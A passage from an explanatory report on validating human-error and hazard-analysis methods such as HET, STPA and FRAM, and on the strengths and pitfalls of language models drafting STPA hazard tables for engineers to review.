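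The analysts had another advantage because Harris and colleagues based part of the pilots' questionnaire on the same task analysis they gave the analysts. Pilots could add other errors, but any outside the task analysis were probably less likely to appear on either list.

The team then designed a method specifically for cockpits, the Human Error Template (HET). It has twelve error types, such as acting in the wrong direction, acting too late or using the wrong control. Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2006) compared HET with SHERPA, HEIST and a version of HAZOP for human error in *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*. When they checked the predictions against errors that pilots had reported, HET outperformed all three. According to *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit*, the comparison involved 37 analysts, and those using HET had the most hits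 and significantly better sensitivity.

HET's designers ran this comparison themselves, on the kind of task they had built it for, so it is better evidence for tailoring the list of errors to the domain than for a general ranking of the four methods. Chambers similarly tailored HAZOP by adding words such as "misinterpretation" and "drift". An experiment like this one could show whether his words help analysts predict more of an AI system's real failures.

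### STPA and other methods for whole systems

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested three methods that cover people and organisations as well as equipment: STPA, EAST-BL and the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS). Analysts using EAST-BL map the links between people, tasks and information and examine what happens when a link breaks. Those using Net-HARMS look for risks in each task and for new ones that arise when those risks interact.

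Hulme and colleagues compared STPA with two other systems methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. STPA's longer list did not bring a clear gain in accuracy, which is a reason for caution about Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything older methods find and more. The study does not refute that claim, because it did not compare STPA with FMEA or fault trees.

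They measured concurrent validity, which is agreement with a reference analysis, whereas Stanton and Baber's vending-machine study compared predictions with errors that buyers had made. Researchers often have to settle for a reference analysis when a system is large and its accidents are rare. But if an analyst finds a real hazard that the reference omits, that finding will be counted as a false alarm.

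In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' analyses with a reference analysis that Dallat and Salmon had developed and subject experts had reviewed. Individual participants did poorly against it in both groups tested, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's analyses. Experts then examined the false alarms and concluded that they might be credible risks, so some of the participants' apparent mistakes may have been gaps in the reference analysis. Dallat and Salmon had also helped to develop Net-HARMS, the method being tested, so a high score shows that people can use it to reach its developers' conclusions, which may not match what goes wrong.

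Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, used an experiment instead of a reference analysis. In FRAM, the method applied earlier to the doctor's check, the diagram shows which functions should vary when another one does. The researchers took a model of overtaking on a country road and tested it with forty drivers in a simulator, where they changed the behaviour of the other cars. In some runs the car ahead braked abruptly and weaved. In others the oncoming cars sped up from 100 to 120 km/h, which shortened the gaps for overtaking. The researchers checked whether the participants' driving varied where the model had predicted.

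Grabbe and colleagues also changed the conditions in some runs, replacing the car ahead with a truck or adding fog and rain, and they put half of the drivers under time pressure. They concluded that the model's predictive validity was limited and that its results did not carry over to changed conditions unless they adapted the model. They had tested only two of its 210 main functions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rest. Still, it is direct evidence that an analysis can lose accuracy when the surroundings change, and the researchers suggest using such experiments to calibrate a FRAM model rather than validate it.

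### Why several analysts find more than one

The argument for pooling analysts' predictions is that one analyst may find errors that another misses. Suppose that three analysts each find two thirds of the real errors, independently of one another. The probability that all three miss a given error is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27, so together they find the other 26/27, about 96%.

The gain comes entirely from their disagreements. If the three always produced identical lists, together they would still find only 67%. Disagreement lowers a method's measured reliability, but a team that combines several analyses can benefit from it.

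Shared blind spots reduce the gain. Suppose that a fifth of the errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because the task analysis leaves out a step. To find two thirds of all errors, each analyst must now find five sixths of the visible ones. Together the three find

0.8 × [1 − (1/6)³] ≈ 0.80

or 80% instead of 96%. More analysts working from the same task analysis would add almost nothing. The team would do better to ask someone who knows the missing step.

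In the vending-machine data, 29 of the 36 TAFEI students predicted at the first attempt that buyers would forget their change, but only one predicted that they would push the flap too early. The published counts for each error imply that three of these students chosen at random would together have predicted about seven of the nine errors on average. If all nine had been equally easy to foresee, the average would have been nearly eight.

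Pooling also collects false alarms. Take three analysts like the one in the worked example, each with six hits out of nine and six false alarms out of 31, and assume that they make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for combining the lists | Real errors found, out of nine | False alarms | Sensitivity | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst alone | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Keep whatever any of the three predicts | 8.7 | 14.7 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
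| Keep only what at least two predict | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

If the team keeps every error that any analyst predicted, it finds nearly all the real ones, but its scores hardly change because the false alarms more than double. If it keeps only the errors that two analysts predicted, its scores are much better, but it misses a quarter of the real errors. A team looking for ways a patient could be injured should usually prefer the longer list, since it can review a false alarm in a few minutes. It can still use the number of analysts who named each hazard to decide which to examine first. It should not delete the hazards that only one analyst named, because it would almost certainly lose errors like the one with the flap.

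The experiments give mixed support for pooling. Dallat and colleagues found a clear benefit. In related work on cockpit errors, Stanton pooled predictions from several analysts and several methods, and the combination did better than three of the four methods alone, but not better than HET. Adding weaker methods to a good one can therefore make the result worse. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* similarly warns that combining unreliable analyses produces more false alarms as well as more hits.

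### Hazards that have not happened yet

All these scores count a prediction as wrong if the predicted error was not observed. This is reasonable for common errors. If an analyst predicts that buyers will often press the wrong button and none of 75 buyers does, she was probably wrong.

Counting a predicted error as a false alarm because nobody observed it is a mistake when the error is rare. An error that occurs on average once in 100 purchases has a 47% chance of not appearing in 75 purchases, and one that occurs once in 1,000 has a 93% chance. An analyst who correctly predicted either error could easily be scored as having raised a false alarm. The most serious hazards are often rare, so this scoring can penalise analysts for the predictions that matter most. A predicted hazard may also not appear because the team acted on the prediction and prevented it.

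In the worked example, suppose that three of the analyst's six false alarms are real errors that nobody has seen yet. With enough observation they would become hits, and her MCC would rise from 0.43 to 0.64. If the three unseen errors were instead among her 25 correct rejections, they would become misses, and her MCC would fall to 0.29. Researchers can't tell from the original data which case is closer to the truth.

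A miss is stronger evidence than a prediction that nobody has yet observed, because the error happened and the analyst had not listed it. Studies of rare harm should therefore report hits and misses separately from unobserved predictions, and state how much use the researchers observed. Forty-six pilots with an average of nearly 1,200 hours in the same type of aircraft had many more chances to notice an unusual error than researchers watching 75 purchases. Researchers can also test analysts on past incidents, provided that hindsight doesn't influence the analysts.

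Some misses also matter more than others, but both scores give equal weight to forgetting the change and forgetting the landing gear. A hospital choosing a method would want to know which one helps analysts find the dangerous errors, so researchers should agree beforehand how severe each error is and report the severe ones separately.

### The missing test on an AI system

None of these experiments compared analysts' predictions of an AI system's failures with the failures that occurred. The Arizona study concerned an automated vehicle, but its participants sorted known causes after the crash. The FRAM model covered both automated and human driving, but the researchers measured only how cars behaved with human drivers. The scores from vending machines and cockpits are therefore only a rough guide to how well the methods would work on a trained model.

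An AI scribe would suit such a test because the study by Fox and colleagues suggests that scribes' errors are common enough to count. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same description of the scribe and the same amount of time, but teach only one group to use SHERPA. They would decide what counts as a correct prediction before anyone read the scribe's notes.

The researchers could then compare the predictions with notes from general practice and from an emergency department. If SHERPA users had predicted six of the nine error types seen in general practice but only six of the twenty seen in the emergency department, the difference would show how much less complete the predictions were in the new setting. A few hundred consultations would be enough to test predictions of errors that occur in one note in fifty. An error that occurs once in 100,000 notes would probably not appear,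 so that prediction would remain untested.

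## Hazard analyses drafted by language models

An STPA team considers the same four types of unsafe action for every control action in its diagram. This is tedious, and several research groups now have a language model write the entries for an engineer to review. The engineer has to decide whether the draft is right and what it leaves out.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent tool of this kind, Constitutional Meta-STPA. Its "constitution" is a list of principles, such as a rule against inventing safety standards, that the program adds to the model's instructions. "Meta" refers to using the tool to analyse itself.

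### A slot for every action

The engineer supplies a short description of the system and its possible control actions. The model proposes losses, hazards, controllers and the actions each controller can take. An ordinary program then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why that type doesn't apply. For each unsafe action, the program also creates a slot for a matching safety constraint.

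The three control actions in the clinical use of the sepsis alarm would make 12 slots, so the model couldn't leave out the case of a late alarm. A program can count the entries to check that every slot is filled.

However, the slots cover only the actions in the diagram. If the model leaves out the nurse who decides whether to call the doctor, the table has no slots for her decision, and the program still counts 12 out of 12 slots as filled. A full table can also contain weak entries. In the tool's analysis of itself, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none as "not applicable". This is suspicious because "stopped too soon or continued too long" applies only to actions with a duration, and some of the tool's actions, such as distributing a report, have none.

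"Not applicable" sometimes meant that the model had failed to answer. Eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers stopped partway, and the program recorded those slots as not applicable. The program logs these cases, but a reviewer has to look for them.

The program also runs eight checks on the finished text. They flag vague words such as "timely", unfamiliar standards and claims that the analysis is complete. If any errors remain, the program won't produce a PDF or email the report unless the engineer gives a written reason. These checks can catch careless drafting, but a constraint such as "the nurse shall check the sensor every 17 minutes" would probably pass even if nobody had a reason for choosing 17.

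### From 45 to 183 entries

Tetteh and colleagues had models from five companies draft hazard analyses of an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These figures appear to count slots, including those marked "not applicable", because the totals for individual systems are multiples of four. If so, GPT-4o listed about 11 control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 about 46. Claude may have included controllers that GPT-4o overlooked or split the same actions more finely, but the totals don't show which. At five minutes an entry, a reviewer would need just under four hours to check 45 entries and about fifteen hours to check 183.

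An engineer can easily repeat the analysis after changing the system, and the tool can compare the old and new versions. But some of the differences may come from the model rather than the change. In three analyses of the unchanged tool, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 253 entries, with a standard deviation of 17. Companies may also update a hosted model without notice. A team should therefore analyze the old system description again alongside the new one before attributing a new hazard to the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number of entries every time, but a consistent model can still miss the same hazards in every run.

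### The tool analyses itself

The constitution has 21 principles for writing an analysis and eight for running the tool, such as logging every call to the model. Tetteh and colleagues derived the eight by applying STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. They then had the tool analyse itself and used a keyword search to see which principles its text reflected.

| Models | Writing principles found, out of 21 | Running principles found, out of 8 |
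|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the models' ability, and that strong models can recover the principles from the tool's design alone. The second claim goes too far, because the models had all 29 principles in their instructions. The instructions even included directions to raise particular unsafe actions, such as a silent change of model version.

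The first claim is also uncertain. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding components, the weaker pair's score rose from 3 to 8 out of 8. Longer texts give a keyword search more to match. Still, under the full constitution, the weaker pair's analyses of the brake, pump and drone scored zero on the eight principles, so the search detects something specific to AI tools.

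An earlier, exploratory run had suggested that the models found more of the eight principles as the constitution grew stronger, and all eight only with the full version. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with the random settings fixed, the pattern disappeared. The weaker pair found six of the eight with no constitution and three with the full one. Further repeats suggested that most of this variation was noise.

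The researchers also wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, such as invented citations or missing types of unsafe action. On a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe), the average score rose from 1.03 without a constitution to 1.85 with the 21 writing principles. A general set of principles for AI behaviour scored only 1.05, so the improvement came from the specific instructions. But the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, and the score measures how well the model follows good practice, not whether it finds more real hazards.

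Tetteh and colleagues did not compare the tool's output with real incidents or with experts' analyses of the same systems. They call the comparison with experts the most important validation still to be done. The infusion pump would be a good system to start with, because regulators collect reports of pump failures.

### Drafts compared with expert analyses

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT's analyses of an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand with published expert analyses. When ChatGPT did the whole STPA from one request, it missed some of the unsafe control actions that the experts had identified. When people guided it step by step, it found all of them and some new ones. It found the most when experts examined each answer before asking the next question, but this method also took the most time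 and skill.

A prompt written for STPA raised the share of correct entries by about nine percentage points compared with no special prompt, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than a general prompt. Teams may therefore have to choose between fewer incorrect entries and more correct ones, as human analysts do.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA models built by engineers and researchers. Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), two analysts judged a model's answers in a hazard analysis of a simple water heater. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% of those answers contained something useful, and that Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of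 the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced needed expert correction. Newer models may do better, but a draft with no wrong entries can still leave out a hazard.

### The competence shadow

Siddique, an independent researcher, argues that reading a model's draft can make an engineer worse at finding hazards the draft missed. He calls this the "competence shadow" and describes four causes. The draft influences which kinds of hazard the engineer considers. Checking its entries takes time she could spend looking for other hazards. If she thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft, she may doubt herself and drop it. Her managers may also give her less time because the model wrote the draft in minutes.

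Two identical hazard tables can deserve different levels of trust. Suppose two teams each produce a table for a sepsis alarm, and neither table mentions a loose sensor. One team spent two days looking for hazards on the ward before using a model to format its table. The other checked the spelling and logic of a model's draft. The first team's omission is at least weak evidence that loose sensors are not a problem on the ward, but the second team's provides almost no evidence because nobody looked for hazards there.

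Siddique's formula for the share of hazards found has two parts: what the model finds, plus what the engineer adds from the remainder. Let m be the share the model finds, h the share the engineer would find alone, and s the fraction of her ability that survives reading the draft. For one engineer, the expected share is

m + (1 − m) × s × h

In his example, the model finds 65% of hazards and the engineer would find 85% alone. After reading the draft, she can still think of 80% of the possible hazards, spends 30% of her effort looking for new ones, keeps 70% of those she finds and has 60% of the usual time. Multiplying these gives s ≈ 0.10. Out of 100 hazards, the model misses 35. The engineer would have found about 30 of these by herself, but now finds only three. Together they find 68, compared with 85 if she had worked alone.

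Siddique did not test this on people. He chose the numbers for illustration and calls for experiments to measure them. Multiplying by 30% for search effort also assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% of the hazards, but people often find the obvious ones first. With his other figures unchanged, the draft would help if the engineer kept more than about two thirds of her ability. If s stayed at 0.10, his formula would require the model to find about 84% of the hazards to match the engineer working alone, though he gives 74%.

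### Who should go first

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. His example uses three engineers for independent work but only one for machine-first work, and includes time pressure only in the machine-first figure. The last column uses his formulas with one engineer and no time pressure throughout:

| Way of working | What happens | Siddique's figure | One engineer, no time pressure |
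|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | The engineer reviews the model's draft | 68% | 70% |
| Human first | The engineer writes a list, then asks the model for gaps | 90% | 90% |
| Independent, then merged | Each writes a list without seeing the other's | 88% | 84% |
| Paperwork only | The model formats and cross-references the engineer's work | 84% | 84% |

The 84% for independent work is odd because the engineer alone finds 85%, and a merged list that keeps everything can't contain fewer hazards than hers. The formula deducts hazards that nobody can see when it scores the merged list, but not when it scores hers. The figures therefore show only that machine-first work does badly if the shadow is as strong as Siddique assumes, not whether human-first or independent work is better.

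Experiments in other fields support parts of Siddique's argument. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted faults. Those who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its findings and mostly looked at the lines it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers who started without a review, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. The study supports Siddique's claim about attention, but it didn't find the large fall in quality that his example predicts.

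*Timing Matters*, a 2025 experiment, gives some evidence that using a language model early frames writers' ideas. Writers who used a model from the start had ideas more similar to the model's than writers who first thought alone did (similarity scores of 0.90 and 0.65). They also had fewer ideas (3.9 against 5.6), though that difference could be due to chance.

Human-first work also has a drawback, because people may ignore good advice once they have made up their minds. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's conclusions at once, and the other had to record a provisional diagnosis first. The first group accepted 71% of the findings the AI flagged, and the second accepted 65%. For critical findings the difference was only two percentage points. Overall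 accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, although the AI alone reached 94%.

The radiologists who went first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Siddique's human-first example assumes that engineers accept 70% of the new hazards a model suggests. If they accepted only 5%, the benefit would shrink from about 5 percentage points to 0.3. Engineers may be more willing to add a row to a table than radiologists are to reverse a diagnosis, but their acceptance rate could still be below 70%.

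Having people and models work independently helps most when they find different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 240 proposed code changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the problems the humans had raised. A team that merged the two lists would keep the human findings but also have to check many suggestions from the model.

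Analysts can also use two independent lists to estimate roughly how many hazards both missed. Suppose that, after removing false alarms, the engineers have 40 hazards, the model has 50 and 25 appear on both lists. The model found 25 of the engineers' 40, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 50 / 0.625 = 80 in total. The merged list contains 65, so about 15 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because some hazards are hard for both the engineers and the model to find. If the engineers had read the model's list first, the overlap would be useless for this calculation.

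None of these experiments tested whether engineers or the model should go first in hazard analysis. Until one does, engineers could reasonably handle serious hazards by drawing the control diagram and saving their own list before seeing the model's. The model can then fill every slot in their diagram and separately draw its own from the system description to reveal controllers they missed. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, found language models effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions once a control structure existed. For routine entries, a team might reasonably let the model go first to save time, despite the risk.

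### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor can't tell from the finished table how a team worked. Siddique recommends asking which working order the team used for each part, whether the model was good enough for that order, and where each safety claim came from. The following records would help answer those questions:

| Record | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| The engineers' own list, dated before they saw the draft | Which hazards they found without the model |
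| The control diagram and its authors | Whether anyone looked for missing people and decisions |
| Rows that engineers added, changed or rejected, with reasons | Whether the review went beyond editing |
| Slots marked "not applicable" | Whether each has a reason or is just a failed answer |
| The model's version, instructions and full answers | Whether the draft came from the current system description |
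| Results on similar systems with known hazards | How much the model tends to miss |

Constitutional Meta-STPA records the model, settings and time of each call, but by default it stores only digital fingerprints of the instructions and answers. An assessor can use a fingerprint to confirm that a text hasn't changed, but can't reconstruct the text from it. The team therefore has to keep the full text and protect any confidential details in it.

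The assessor could also ask the team to test how well its reviewers find hazards that a draft omits. The team could remove ten known hazards from a draft and give it to one group of engineers, while a second group analysed the same system without a draft. If the first group found three of the ten and the second found eight, the draft would probably be narrowing the reviewers' search, and the team should stop having a language model write the first draft for that kind of system.
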